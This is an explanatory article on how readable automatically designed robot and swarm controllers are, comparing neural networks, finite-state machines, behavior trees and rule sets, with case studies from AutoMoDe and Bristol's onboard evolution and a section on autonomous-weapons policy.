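# Human-readable representations for automatically designed robot controllers

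## What a robot controller is and what it means to read one

A robot controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings, and anything the robot keeps in memory, into actions. On a small wheeled robot, the readings might be the brightness on either side and the distance to the nearest object, and the actions might be two wheel speeds. The program runs in a loop, often many times a second. Its representation is the form it is written in, which can be a neural network, a finite-state machine, a behavior tree, a set of if-then rules, or ordinary code.

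An engineer can write a controller by hand, but in automatic design a search algorithm produces it. The algorithm generates many candidate controllers, runs each one, usually in simulation, and gives it a score called its fitness. It then drops the low scorers, makes altered copies of the high scorers and repeats the cycle, sometimes for thousands of rounds. People supply the scoring formula and the representation. For a robot that should find a lamp, the formula might be the average brightness over two minutes minus a penalty for each collision. People don't need to know beforehand how a good controller works, and they may not understand the one the search produces.

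A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local information without a central commander, usually all running the same controller. Swarm engineers want emergent behavior, such as forming a cluster, forming a chain or traveling in a common direction, which comes from interactions among the robots and is not contained in any single robot's controller. *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (Jones, Winfield and colleagues, 2019) points out that it is difficult to work backwards from the desired group behavior to the rules for one robot. Automatic design avoids this difficulty by searching for controllers, scoring the whole group's behavior and keeping what works.

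That leaves an engineer with a program that performs well but no written explanation of why. If people can read the program, can they work out from it what the group of robots will do?

### One small controller in four forms

Take a robot that should go toward light and turn away from obstacles. It has two inputs. L gives the direction of the light, from −1 (fully to the right) through 0 (straight ahead) to +1 (fully to the left). P gives the nearness of whatever is in front, from 0 (nothing in range) to 1 (touching). Its outputs are the speeds of its left and right wheels, and it turns toward the slower one. As a neural network with no intermediate layer, the controller is six numbers:

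```
left wheel  = 0.4 − 0.3·L + 0.2·P
right wheel = 0.4 + 0.3·L − 1.0·P
```

A reader can work out by hand what this robot does. With the light ahead and nothing near, both wheels run at 0.4 and the robot drives straight. With the light fully to the left, the left wheel runs at 0.1 and the right at 0.7, so the robot curves left. If it touches an obstacle with the light ahead, the left wheel runs at 0.6 and the right at −0.6, so it spins right on the spot. No line gives obstacles priority over light, so the reader has to use algebra to find when the robot turns away from an obstacle. Right wheel minus left wheel is 0.6·L − 1.2·P, so the robot turns right whenever P is more than half of L. When P is exactly half of L, the robot drives straight even if an obstacle is in front of it. With the light fully to the left and an obstacle at P = 0.5, for example, both wheels run at 0.2, and the robot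 moves slowly toward the obstacle until P rises a little further and it turns away.

A controller with only six numbers is relatively easy to read. Evolved networks often have an extra layer of units between inputs and outputs, each applying a nonlinear function, and a reader can then learn little from a glance at the signs of the weights.

A finite-state machine divides the same job into named states, with conditions for moving between them:

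```
SEEK    steer toward the light     → AVOID when P > 0.5
AVOID   spin right                 → SEEK  when P < 0.2
```

Here "steer toward the light" stands for the network's formula without its P terms, and "spin right" stands for wheel speeds of 0.6 and −0.6. It is now clear that obstacles take priority. But the machine has memory, so when P is between 0.2 and 0.5, the same sensor readings produce two different actions depending on the robot's current state, and a reader cannot predict the action from the readings alone. The names can also mislead, because a person chose the label AVOID and it would have no effect on the robot's actions even if the behavior it names steered into walls.

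In a behavior tree, the inner nodes decide at every time step which condition or action at the leaves runs next:

```
fallback
 ├─ sequence
 │    ├─ is P > 0.5?
 │    └─ spin right
 └─ steer toward the light
```

A sequence node runs its children in order until one fails. A fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds. So the robot spins right if something is close and otherwise steers toward the light, and the reader can see this priority in the tree's top-to-bottom order. Because this tree has no memory, a robot that has spun just far enough to bring P down to 0.49 turns straight back toward the light, perhaps into the same obstacle, and may alternate between spinning and steering for some time. The state machine would have kept spinning until P fell below 0.2. Neither text describes this alternation, so the reader has to run the program mentally to find it.

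The last form is a set of if-then rules:

```
1. if P > 0.5      spin right
2. if L > 0.1      curve left
3. if L < −0.1     curve right
4. otherwise       drive straight
```

This form is appealing because each rule makes sense by itself. But when two rules apply at once, the outcome depends on a convention outside the rules. If an obstacle is close and the light is to the left, for instance, the conditions of rules 1 and 2 both hold. The controller in this example uses the first matching rule. Other systems take a vote among the matching rules, or weight them by past success.

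All four versions fit the same English description, but one example shows how much they differ. Suppose the light is fully to the left and an obstacle is moderately near, at P = 0.4.

| Form | What the robot does | What the reader needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Gentle left curve (wheels at 0.18 and 0.30) | Arithmetic |
| State machine | Sharp left curve in SEEK, right spin in AVOID | The current state |
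| Behavior tree | Sharp left curve (wheels at 0.1 and 0.7) | The code behind "steer toward the light" |
| If-then rules | Left curve, by rule 2 | The wheel speeds behind "curve left" |

### What one robot does, why, and what many do

The table shows what the robot will do in a given situation. Researchers call a controller simulatable if a person can work this out correctly in reasonable time, and they can test for this with human participants.

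A reader may also ask why the robot acts as it does, which can be a question about mechanism or purpose. In terms of mechanism, the robot spun right because P was above 0.5. A reader can point to the line responsible in the tree or the rules, but in the network the action came from a sum to which every term contributed. The question about purpose is why the threshold is 0.5 and not 0.3. One can ask the engineer who wrote a controller by hand, but for an evolved controller the only explanation is that 0.5 happened to score at least as well as its competitors during the search. A search can also leave behind branches that do nothing, and a reader who assumes that every line has a purpose will invent one for them.

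Even someone who understands the behavior tree completely may not be able to predict what many robots running it will do together. Suppose fifty of them are in a walled arena with one lamp. A simple proximity sensor responds to another robot much as it does to a wall, so "obstacle" now also covers neighbors, which the tree never mentions. The first robots reach the lamp, and later ones run into them and spin right. They might settle into a ring, or the crowd might start to circulate because they all spin the same way. The robots in front might also shade the lamp from the ones behind, which would then drift off. A reader of the tree can list these outcomes, but which to expect depends on the size and number of the robots, the range of their sensors and the height of the lamp.

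A little notation shows where the missing information sits. For robot number i in a group of N:

```
action_i   = π(reading_i, memory_i)
reading_i  = h_i(positions of all N robots, arena)
```

The printed controller is π. Predicting what one robot will do in a given situation requires only applying π to a given reading. Predicting what the group will do also requires working out the readings, which depend, through h, on what all the other robots did a moment earlier. The robots' actions change their positions, which change the readings and therefore the next actions. The printed controller does not describe h or include N.

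The same controller can produce very different behavior when only the number of robots changes. If robots wander at random in an arena of fixed size, the rate at which they meet grows roughly with the number of possible pairs, N(N − 1)/2. Five robots make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. Each robot can then run into 49 others instead of 4, so it may spend most of its time on the "spin right" leaf, which a lone robot uses only near walls.

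Anyone who has π, h, N and a description of the arena can still find out how the group behaves by running a simulation and watching it. Reading a controller is different from simulating the swarm, and researchers disagree about how much they can learn from reading alone.

Alan Winfield, Simon Jones and colleagues at the University of Bristol and the University of the West of England argue for controllers that people can read. They moved the evolutionary search onto the robots themselves, where it produced working behavior trees in under 15 minutes. They argue that because the controllers are trees, a human user can query, explain and even improve them. They worked out how one evolved tree for pushing frisbees functioned, then used what they had learned to engineer a significantly better version. In Robohub's *Robots can now learn to swarm on the go* (2019), Winfield calls the system "transparent: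 its decision making process is understandable by humans", and contrasts it with deep learning, where it is almost impossible to find out why a particular decision was made. Jones adds in the same article that readable controllers let engineers analyze and verify automatic designs before using them.

The opposing view is that a swarm's behavior arises from interactions between robots, which the controller's text does not contain, so a person can understand every line and still be wrong about what the group will do. The Bristol paper's starting point partly supports this view. Search is needed largely because people cannot easily predict group behavior from individual rules, and a person reading an evolved tree has to make the same prediction.

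Inventing rules means searching an enormous space, whereas a reader has one finished controller and can usually watch it run. Explaining a behavior after seeing it is easier than predicting it beforehand, and the improved tree is evidence that such explanations can be good enough to act on. That evidence comes from reading combined with watching, though, and predicting behavior from the text alone would be a harder test. Winfield also uses "transparent" to describe the decision-making process, meaning why a robot acts as it does. A swarm can be fully transparent in this sense even if its collective behavior surprises the engineers who built it.

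### Who asks for understandable controllers

Engineers want to read the controllers that an automated search produces so that they can repair and certify them. Robohub lists civilian applications for the Bristol work: environmental monitoring, disaster recovery, infrastructure maintenance, logistics and agriculture. However, the official texts most directly relevant to understanding autonomous machines concern weapons.

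The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets US policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It also includes guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. The directive was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published after the memorandum, still treated the update as pending.

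The directive treats the weapon system, including armed platforms, as the unit to assess. CSIS wants a wider unit, arguing that the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is now as much a part of the weapon as the drone is. Assessors would then also have to examine how the components interact.

In September 2020, during a round of UN talks on autonomous weapons, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published a report on predictability and understandability in military AI. According to the outline in *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, the report first explains the two concepts, what each depends on and how they are related. In *AI in the Military Domain* (2025), UNIDIR warns that poor or biased data may lead to unpredictable and harmful outcomes, and lists the "black box" nature of AI systems among the risks.

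The UN talks came close to writing down such requirements. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The July 2026 draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, according to a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026). Pakistan's delegate explained the purpose of each term in the final week, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). To judge whether an attack will be lawful, a commander must be able to anticipate the system's behavior (predictability), and the system must behave that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability are for the investigation afterwards. Russia's delegate objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody had settled how they would apply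 in practice. In another United Nations transcript, a different delegation suggested adding the qualifier "adequately", because a system needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment.

The group adopted its report by consensus at the start of September, and the final version drops all four terms, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports. The remaining wording is looser. The group's chair presented the result a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and said that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The phrase "can understand" is deliberately weaker than "understand". According to the United Nations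 transcript, the chair had told delegates during the drafting that actual understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that understanding is possible. In late November, CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported a further agreement to keep talking, which left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

No passage in these texts specifically mentions swarms, but the UN wording can cover them. The experts' report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), observes that earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated, and that the looser phrase includes networks whose members swap roles as circumstances change. It may then be impossible to determine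 in advance which combination counts as the system. On that reading, fifty cooperating robots could be one system, and people would have to be able to understand the effects of all fifty. Even a readable printout of their shared controller would explain only part of those effects.

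## Finite-state machines as the target of automatic design

The two-state machine for the light-seeking robot changed state whenever a sensor reading crossed a threshold. Researchers who search for swarm controllers often use a probabilistic finite-state machine instead, in which a robot that meets the condition for a change makes it only with some probability. Such a machine has four parts:

```
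S     a short list of states
s0    the state in which the robot starts
b     one behavior per state, turning readings into wheel speeds
T     a list of transitions: (from, to, condition, probability)
```

At each time step, the robot applies the current state's behavior to its sensor readings, then checks the transitions out of that state. If a transition's condition holds, the robot follows it with the listed probability, which can be fixed or depend on the readings. Setting every probability to 1 gives an ordinary deterministic machine.

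The conditions for two transitions can hold in the same step, so the definition also needs a tie-breaking rule. In *Evolving State Machines as Robot Controllers*, Den Toom (2019) picks one at random. In *Evolving Behavior Coordination for Mobile Robots using Distributed Finite-State Automata*, Petrovič takes the first one in a fixed order. State diagrams usually omit this rule.

### A machine that gathers robots on a black patch

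Suppose a swarm should gather on a black patch of floor 60 cm across. The machine below uses ready-made parts from AutoMoDe, a family of design methods from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, with numbers made up for the example:

```
EXPLORE   drive straight, turn away from obstacles
            → STOP      if the floor is black, with probability 0.5
STOP      stand still
            → EXPLORE   with probability 1 / (1 + eⁿ),
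                        where n = number of robots within 70 cm
```

The AutoMoDe experiments use the e-puck, a small two-wheeled research robot. This example assumes that it takes 10 control steps per second and drives at 12 cm per second. The robot starts in EXPLORE and stays in that state on gray floor. Once it drives onto the patch, it has an even chance of stopping at each step, so it stops after two steps on average, about 2.4 cm past the edge. Robots will therefore collect near the edge, where they may block later arrivals. With a stopping probability of 0.02 instead of 0.5, a robot would drive for 50 steps on average, or 60 cm, which is the full width of the patch.

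In STOP, the chance of leaving falls steeply as neighbors gather:

| Neighbors in range | Chance of leaving per step | Average length of one stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 seconds |
| 3 | 0.047 | 2 seconds |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 15 seconds |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 5 minutes |

A robot spends longer on the patch than the time in the last column, because when it goes back to EXPLORE it is still on black floor and will probably stop again a step or two later. Crossing the middle of the patch takes about 50 steps of driving, split into about 25 short bursts with a stop after each. A robot with no neighbors gets across in about 10 seconds. With five neighbors in range the whole time, the stops add up to more than six minutes. A reader can work this out only by following the loop between the two states, because neither transition shows it on its own.

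### How a search builds and changes a machine

AutoMoDe ("automatic modular design") builds state machines from twelve parts that people wrote in advance. The six behaviors are exploring, stopping, moving toward or away from a light, and moving toward or away from neighboring robots. The six conditions are black floor, gray floor, white floor, many neighbors, few neighbors, and a fixed probability that ignores the sensors. The search determines the number of states, the behavior in each, the transitions between them, and the values of parameters such as the 0.5 in the example.

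*An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) limited these machines to four states with at most four outgoing transitions each. The largest possible diagram therefore has 4 circles and 16 arrows, and every label comes from a list of 12. It fits on one page, and a person can trace each path through it. The neural network used for comparison in the Brussels experiments has 50 unnamed weights. *AutoMoDe* (Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues, 2014) describes its machines as "naturally human-readable", but it restricted the search to ready-made parts mainly to get controllers that would still work on physical robots.

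The first AutoMoDe method, Vanilla, searches with an algorithm called F-race, which samples many machines, simulates each from different starting positions, and discards any that a statistical test shows to be worse than another. Each task in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* used 200,000 simulations, which took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on a cluster with 400 processor cores. A later method, Chocolate, repeats the race several times and samples each new batch close to the previous survivors. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, found that this change was enough to beat human experts who assembled machines from the same human-written parts.

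Evolutionary searches change machines by mutation and crossover. In den Toom's method, ESMAC, a mutation can change a threshold, swap the sensor in a condition, add or remove a condition, or switch a transition off while keeping its contents for later. Crossover exchanges states between two machines, along with some of their transitions. One variant starts with a single state and adds more as it runs. Its average number of states kept growing, probably because a larger machine can do everything a smaller one can. Den Toom concluded that the fitness score should include a penalty for each state.

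Removing states is harder than adding them, because other states may have transitions to the removed state. Petrovič describes work by William Spears and Diana Gordon, who evolved machines for a game of capturing territory. They found that deleting a state hurt performance too much and suggested merging or splitting states instead. They also found that machines made less use of states added late in the search. *Decentralized evolution of robotic behavior using finite state machines*, a 2009 paper on swarms that evolve their controllers while running, describes a mutation operator that protects the parts of a machine involved in good behavior, which leaves the search fewer things to change.

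### Comparisons with neural networks

A fair comparison of two representations uses the same task and, as far as possible, the same search method. In *Towards the light*, Pintér-Bartha, Sobe and Elmenreich (2012) compared evolved neural networks with evolved state machines. The design tool in *FREVO* makes such comparisons easier because the representation is a separate component that an engineer can replace without changing the task or the search method.

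*Evolving Controllers for a Transformable Wheel Mobile Robot* (Clark, Cissell and Moore, 2018) compares evolved finite-state machines with evolved neural networks on Adabot, a simulated four-wheeled robot that can push struts out of its wheels to climb over obstacles. The robot had 30 seconds to visit four points in order. The state machine had three steering states, FORWARD, LEFT and RIGHT, plus a formula for extending the struts. The network had three inputs, three outputs and 12 weights. Over 20 evolutionary runs each, on a course without obstacles, both types of controller reached a fitness of 9.7 out of 10, the state machines in fewer than 10 rounds of search and the networks in about 120.

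The state machines did better than the networks on harder courses. Clark and colleagues evolved both again among about 31 randomly placed boxes, then tested the best controllers on three new courses that were four times as long and had twice as many obstacles. The state machines still reached two points on average, while the networks often failed to reach one. This is weaker evidence for state machines than it looks, because a person had drawn the three states and supplied good starting values. Evolution only had to tune 11 numbers in a design that already worked, whereas the networks started from nothing.

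Reading the controllers was useful. The best network always ran the right wheels at full speed and steered only with the left ones, so it could turn only left. Clark and colleagues saw this by plotting the wheel speeds. They report that they could learn only a limited amount about the behavior from the weights, even in such a small network. They then wrote a two-state controller by hand that turned both ways, like the state machine, and steered smoothly, like the network. It finished the course without obstacles in 9.9 seconds, a tenth of a second faster than the evolved controllers. As with the improved frisbee-pushing tree from Bristol, people learned enough from evolved controllers to write a better one, though here they needed to understand only one robot.

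ESMAC is a harder test for state machines because evolution also has to invent what each state does. Each state contains its own small neural network with no hidden layer. Den Toom evolved controllers for a simulated robot with 24 sensor inputs that had to reach a light without hitting obstacles. Over 10 evolutionary runs for each type of controller, machines with three or five states scored about as well as plain neural networks.

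However, only two of the ten three-state machines ever changed state on the training courses. On a second task, finding a light and then getting as far from it as possible, the three-state machines spent 99.0% of their time in a single state and the five-state machines 99.9%. Den Toom also tried starting the search from a handwritten machine that switched between states, but most of the population had lost the switches within five generations. A state machine that stays in one state is just the network inside that state, so the equal scores mostly come from comparing neural networks with other neural networks.

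The two machines that switched may have been more robust, though this comparison covers only four controllers. In 200 runs with randomly placed obstacles, they reached the light 141 times, against 121 for the two best machines that did not switch.

Neural networks can outperform state machines in simulation but do worse on physical swarms. In *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* (Ligot, 2020), 20 e-pucks had two minutes to gather on one of two black spots. Each design method produced 10 controllers, and each controller ran once in simulation and once on the robots. EvoStick's evolved neural networks did significantly better than Chocolate's state machines in simulation and significantly worse in reality. Francesca and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal, which they explain by analogy with overfitting in machine learning. A network with many free weights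 can adapt to quirks of the simulator that raise its score but are absent from the real arena. A state machine assembled from a few fixed parts is less expressive, so it has fewer ways to exploit those quirks.

Such a failure occurred in a second task in Ligot's study, in which robots collected imaginary food items and brought them to a nest. In simulation, robots running the neural networks drove in circles that passed through a food source and the nest, and they scored about as well as robots running the state machines. On the physical robots, the circles were much smaller, and the robots clustered near the light that marked the nest. Robots running the state machines mostly explored at random until they found food and then headed for the light, a strategy that does not depend on driving in a circle of exactly the right size.

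Francesca and colleagues trained the same kind of network with Vanilla's search algorithm, and it never did better than EvoStick, so the search algorithm does not explain the difference. The ready-made parts probably matter more than the states and transitions. Ligot found that behavior trees built from the same parts also lost less performance than the networks when they moved to real robots. In *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, Francesca and colleagues tested controllers on five new tasks with 20 robots, running each method's controller 10 times per task. They also asked five swarm researchers to design controllers, once in free code and once as state machines made from Vanilla's parts. Overall, the experts' state machines ranked first and Vanilla's second, and both free code and neural networks ranked significantly lower. The experts presumably understood their own code,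 so readability was not enough to make a controller work well on the robots.

On one of the five tasks, in which robots had to spread out while staying connected, EvoStick's networks did better than Vanilla's state machines on the physical robots. Ready-made parts also have a drawback, as Hasselmann points out in a doctoral thesis from Brussels, because experts in swarm robotics have to create them first.

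### Where reading the diagram goes wrong

A state's name can be accurate but misleading if it describes only part of the robot's behavior. In AutoMoDe, a robot in the "phototaxis" state moves toward a light if it perceives one, and otherwise drives straight ahead while avoiding obstacles. A robot in the "attraction" state moves toward its neighbors, but also drives straight ahead if none are in range. In a dark arena with few robots, three states with different names could produce almost the same motion. The diagram does not show this, so a reader has to consult the modules' code or documentation.

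The problem is worse when the contents of the states are evolved. Each state in an ESMAC machine has 24 inputs, two outputs and 50 adjustable numbers, as many as in the whole EvoStick network. A three-state diagram therefore represents 150 numbers plus the transition conditions. Readers may also infer from it a division of labor that does not exist, since most of these machines spend nearly all their time in one state. To check for this, an engineer has to run the robot and record how long it spends in each state.

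Judging states one at a time can also mislead a reader about how the whole machine behaves. Den Toom tested a variant of ESMAC in which a small network picks the next state, and then ran the most-used state of each machine alone. One of these states drove the robot into a wall most of the time when run alone, but the complete machine worked well because it switched to another state before the collision.

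Larger machines are also harder to read because one state can serve several purposes. Petrovič evolved a machine for parking a robot in a marked square and explained it state by state. The robot loops through states 5, 7 and 8 until it reaches a line, then moves forward through states 2, 11 and 10 and turns right. Later it passes through 2, 11 and 10 again to enter the square, so knowing only that the robot is in state 11 is not enough to tell which part of the maneuver it is carrying out. In another of Petrovič's experiments, the search could use up to 22 states with 10 transitions each. Few people could follow every loop in a diagram with 220 arrows, compared with 16 in AutoMoDe.

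Even a small and accurate diagram of a robot's controller does not show how the robots in a swarm affect each other, which decides the result. In Ligot's gathering task, the fitness was the share of robots on the fuller of two black spots. The best median result in simulation, with up to 200,000 simulation runs for each design, was 13 robots out of 20. If all 20 robots had reached a spot chosen at random, the fuller spot would have held about 12 on average. The robots were good at finding black floor and stopping there, and this behavior is easy to see in a machine that explores and then stops. Whether they would gather on the same spot depended on how they affected each other.

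The behavior of the gathering machine from the start of this section can depend heavily on the number of robots. Suppose 20 robots are in the 4.91-square-meter arena from the Brussels experiments. A circle with a radius of 70 cm covers almost a third of the floor, so a robot has about six others in range even when the swarm is evenly scattered, and somewhat fewer near a wall. If that count stays at six, the first robot to reach the patch stands still for about 40 seconds at a time, although no other robot has joined it there. With only five robots in the same arena, the count is about one, and each stop lasts less than half a second. Rate equations for a whole group use quantities such as the number of robots, the floor area and the sensor range.

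## Behavior trees and programs bred by genetic programming

AutoMoDe's search fills in a diagram of limited size with parts from a fixed list. Genetic programming, an evolutionary search over whole programs, sets fewer limits. It usually stores each program as a tree that can change shape and grow during the search. For example, the formula 0.4 + 0.3·L becomes a plus sign with two branches, one holding 0.4 and the other a multiplication sign with 0.3 and L below it. A behavior tree already has this form, so genetic programming can breed it directly.

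The search starts with random trees, scores them and chooses parents, often by tournament, which means drawing a few trees at random and keeping the fittest. Crossover swaps a node from one parent, along with everything below it, for a node and everything below it from the other. Mutation changes a single tree by replacing one node, growing a new random branch or altering a number such as a threshold. The next generation consists of the offspring and some of the best existing trees.

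Here is a crossover between two trees for the light-seeking robot. A selector is another name for a fallback node.

```
parent A   selector( sequence( is P > 0.5?, spin right ),
                     steer toward the light )
parent B   sequence( is L > 0.1?, curve left )

child      selector( sequence( is P > 0.5?, spin right ),
                     sequence( is L > 0.1?, curve left ) )
```

All of parent B has replaced the last leaf of parent A. The child is a legal program but a poor one, because it gives the robot no action when the way is clear and the light is ahead or to the right. It would probably get a low score and disappear from the population.

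In many programming languages, a random swap can put a true-or-false test where a number belongs, and the program no longer runs. In *Onboard Evolution of Human-Understandable Behaviour Trees for Robot Swarms*, Jones (2020) points out that behavior trees avoid this problem because every node receives the same signal and returns one of the same three values, so any branch can go anywhere. Jones also considered breeding strings of bits that a grammar turns into trees, and calls the choice between the two methods fairly arbitrary.

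Evolved trees tend to fill up with code that does nothing, which researchers call bloat. One explanation is that useless code protects the rest of the program, because the working parts reach the next generation intact when crossover alters a useless branch. Bloat takes up memory and makes it hard for a reader to find the few nodes that matter. A common remedy is to lower the fitness of large programs, much as den Toom recommended for state machines.

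### Ticks and return values

A behavior tree runs in response to ticks, signals that enter at the root at a fixed rate, such as ten times a second. Nodes pass each tick down to their children, and every child immediately returns success, failure or running. A condition returns success if it holds and failure if it doesn't. An action returns running while it is in progress.

Sequences and selectors both tick their children from left to right. A sequence stops at the first child that returns failure or running, and a selector stops at the first that returns success or running. The node then returns the value that stopped it. If no child stops it, a sequence returns success and a selector returns failure. Both have a version with memory, which starts the next tick at the child that was running instead of at the first child.

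Memory can change the robot's behavior a great deal. Suppose that spinning right takes three ticks, and that the action returns running twice and then success:

```
selector
 ├─ sequence
 │    ├─ is P > 0.5?
 │    └─ spin right for three ticks
 └─ steer toward the light
```

Suppose also that each tick of spinning lowers P by 0.10 and each tick of steering toward the light raises it by 0.07.

| Tick | Sequence without memory | Sequence with memory |
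|---|---|---|
| 1 | P = 0.55, condition succeeds, robot spins | P = 0.55, condition succeeds, robot spins |
| 2 | P = 0.45, condition fails, robot steers to light | P = 0.45, no check, robot spins |
| 3 | P = 0.52, condition succeeds, robot spins | P = 0.35, no check, robot spins |
| 4 | P = 0.42, condition fails, robot steers to light | P = 0.25, condition fails, robot steers to light |

Without memory, the robot keeps switching between spinning and steering. With memory, it finishes its turn, but it would keep turning for all three ticks even if the obstacle moved away after the first. In a diagram, the two trees differ only by a dot or an asterisk on one node.

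The designer also has to decide what happens when something more urgent interrupts an action. Jones gives the example of a gardening robot that checks for rain, starts mowing and then has to stop for an hour to charge its battery. If the sequence kept its place during the interruption, the robot would go back to mowing without checking for rain again. So in Jones's version, a node that misses a tick starts over from its first child.

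Behavior trees and state machines can express the same controllers. An engineer can turn a state machine into a tree by storing the current state in memory and giving a selector one branch for each state. Each branch checks the stored state and then tests the transitions out of it in order. Adding a random test to each transition gives a probabilistic state machine. Jones also describes the reverse conversion, but argues that trees are easier to analyze because a person can study one branch at a time, whereas a transition in a state machine can lead anywhere in the diagram.

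### Deleting branches that never run

A search might add a third branch to the light-seeking tree:

```
selector
 ├─ sequence
 │    ├─ is P > 0.5?
 │    └─ spin right
 ├─ steer toward the light          (always returns success)
 └─ sequence
      ├─ is L > 0.9?
      └─ drive backward
```

The selector always stops at "steer toward the light" or earlier, so this robot never backs up when the light is far to the left, though a reader might conclude that it does. In general, one can delete anything to the right of a selector's child that always succeeds, or of a sequence's child that always fails. Here the rule deletes three nodes without changing the robot's behavior.

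Jones wrote software that applies eight such rules repeatedly until the tree stops changing. To check for bugs, Jones simulated nine robots for 60 seconds with the original tree and again with the reduced one, and tested whether all their positions, sensor readings and motor commands matched.

These rules use only the structure of the tree, so they miss branches that never run for physical reasons. A person can look for those branches but may misidentify them. In *Evolving behaviour trees for swarm robotics*, Jones, Studley and colleagues (2018) evolved a tree for 25 kilobots, small robots that move by vibrating and exchange messages over about 10 cm. The robots had five minutes to bring imaginary food to a nest. A fitness of 1 would mean that they all went back and forth between the food and the nest by the shortest route. The best tree from 25 evolutionary runs scored 0.075 in simulation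 and 0.058 on the real robots. A controller that only drove forward scored about 0.03, because some kilobots veer off in arcs that happen to pass through the food and the nest.

Jones and colleagues simplified this tree by hand, from 24 lines to 18. They found a comparison of a reading with itself, which is always true, and two memory slots that the tree reads but never fills. Three branches remained. The first drives the robot forward until it reaches food, and the second turns and drives it until it is out of the food area. The third adds some left turns and tests whether the distance to the nest has shrunk by more than 59 mm in half a second. The researchers conclude that the robot can never pass this test, because a kilobot can't move that far in that time.

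However, the robot estimates this distance from its neighbors' messages. By the paper's definitions, a robot between the nest and the food assumes 500 mm when it receives no messages, and it averages the estimate over five updates. If it then hears from a neighbor in the nest 100 mm away, the latest estimate drops by 400 mm and the average by 80 mm, even if the robot hasn't moved. So it seems the robot can pass the test after all, with another robot's help. The effect would be only a single extra left turn, but it is easy to overlook when thinking about one robot alone. The same paper says that understanding an evolved tree does not make the swarm's emergent behavior predictable, although the researchers hope it will lead to insights.

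### Nine robots and a frisbee

The Bristol experiment with robots that evolve their own controllers includes a much more detailed analysis. Jones and colleagues put nine e-pucks with extra computing power in a 2 by 1.5 meter arena, where the robots had to push a blue frisbee toward one end. Fitness was the frisbee's average speed in that direction, as a fraction of a robot's top speed of 13 cm per second.

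Each robot's camera reported only whether there was blue on the left, in the center or on the right. Its proximity sensors could detect walls and other robots but not the frisbee, which was too low. The robots still relied on a motion-tracking system outside the swarm for compass headings and the positions of neighbors.

Every robot bred its own population of 256 trees and scored them in simulations of the whole swarm. It also broadcast its best tree so that other robots could copy it. Every two minutes, each robot switched to the best tree it had. The experiment consisted of 20 runs of 16 minutes each, with about 3.9 million simulations in all. Jones's thesis lists nine more runs that Jones excluded because a robot had failed or the network was too slow.

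Final fitness averaged 0.21 in the search's simulations and 0.085 on the real robots. In four of the 20 runs, the real frisbee's net movement during the last two minutes was in the wrong direction. Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between simulation and reality in only two runs. But each run provided one real-world measurement of the final trees, so the test could detect only large differences.

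Part of the gap arises in simulation, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring trees also keeps some that scored well by luck. When Jones simulated the final mix of trees from each run again, the average score was only about 0.14.

Jones and colleagues then analyzed one tree from the run with the highest fitness in simulation. It controlled seven of the nine robots and had 134 nodes, of which only 9 turned out to matter:

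```
selector
 ├─ avoid collisions
 └─ selector
      ├─ sequence
      │    ├─ store a direction 39° to the left
      │    ├─ is the frisbee straight ahead?
      │    ├─ set the sideways part of the goal       (B1)
      │    └─ set the forward part of the goal        (B1)
      └─ goal = stored direction + pull to frisbee    (B2)
```

The thesis shows that the automatic rules reduced the tree only to 20 nodes. Jones removed the other 11 by working out what each branch wrote to memory. One branch, for example, stored a direction that another branch always overwrote before the robot could use it. Finding this meant comparing distant parts of the tree, so studying one branch at a time helps less when branches share memory.

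The two behaviors that remain, B1 and B2, are formulas for the direction in which the robot tries to move. With the variables renamed, they are:

```
B1 (frisbee straight ahead)
     goal_forward = blue_left    − 20.7 · back_forward
     goal_left    = near_forward +  6.5 · back_left

B2 (otherwise)
     goal = (length 1, 39° to the left) + 12.3 · blue
```

Each variable is a vector relative to the robot. *Blue* points to the frisbee if the camera can see it, *near* points to the closest obstacle, and *back* has length 1 and points away from the target end. The endings *forward* and *left* mark a vector's two components.

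B2 is fairly easy to understand. The robot drives in a circle to the left until it sees blue, and then the second term, which is much larger than the first, turns it toward the frisbee. When the frisbee is in the center of the picture, B1 takes over.

In B1, the *blue* and *near* terms are too small to matter much. If the robot's heading is off by an angle φ to the left of the target direction, what remains is:

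```
goal_forward ≈ 20.7 · cos φ
goal_left    ≈  6.5 · sin φ
```

When φ is zero, the robot drives straight toward the target end and pushes the frisbee ahead of it. When φ is 10°, the goal is about 3° further to the left, so the robot turns further off course. A robot facing directly away from the target end stands still. This explains some of the tree's success, because robots on the correct side of the frisbee push it and robots on the opposite side don't push it back.

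### From one robot to two

In simulation, a lone robot did not reliably turn back far enough after drifting. In one example, it ended up in B2 permanently, pushing the frisbee around in a circle. The formulas suggest that a single robot might instead stay roughly on course, with B1 letting it drift until the frisbee left the center of the picture, B2 turning it back, and the two continuing to alternate.

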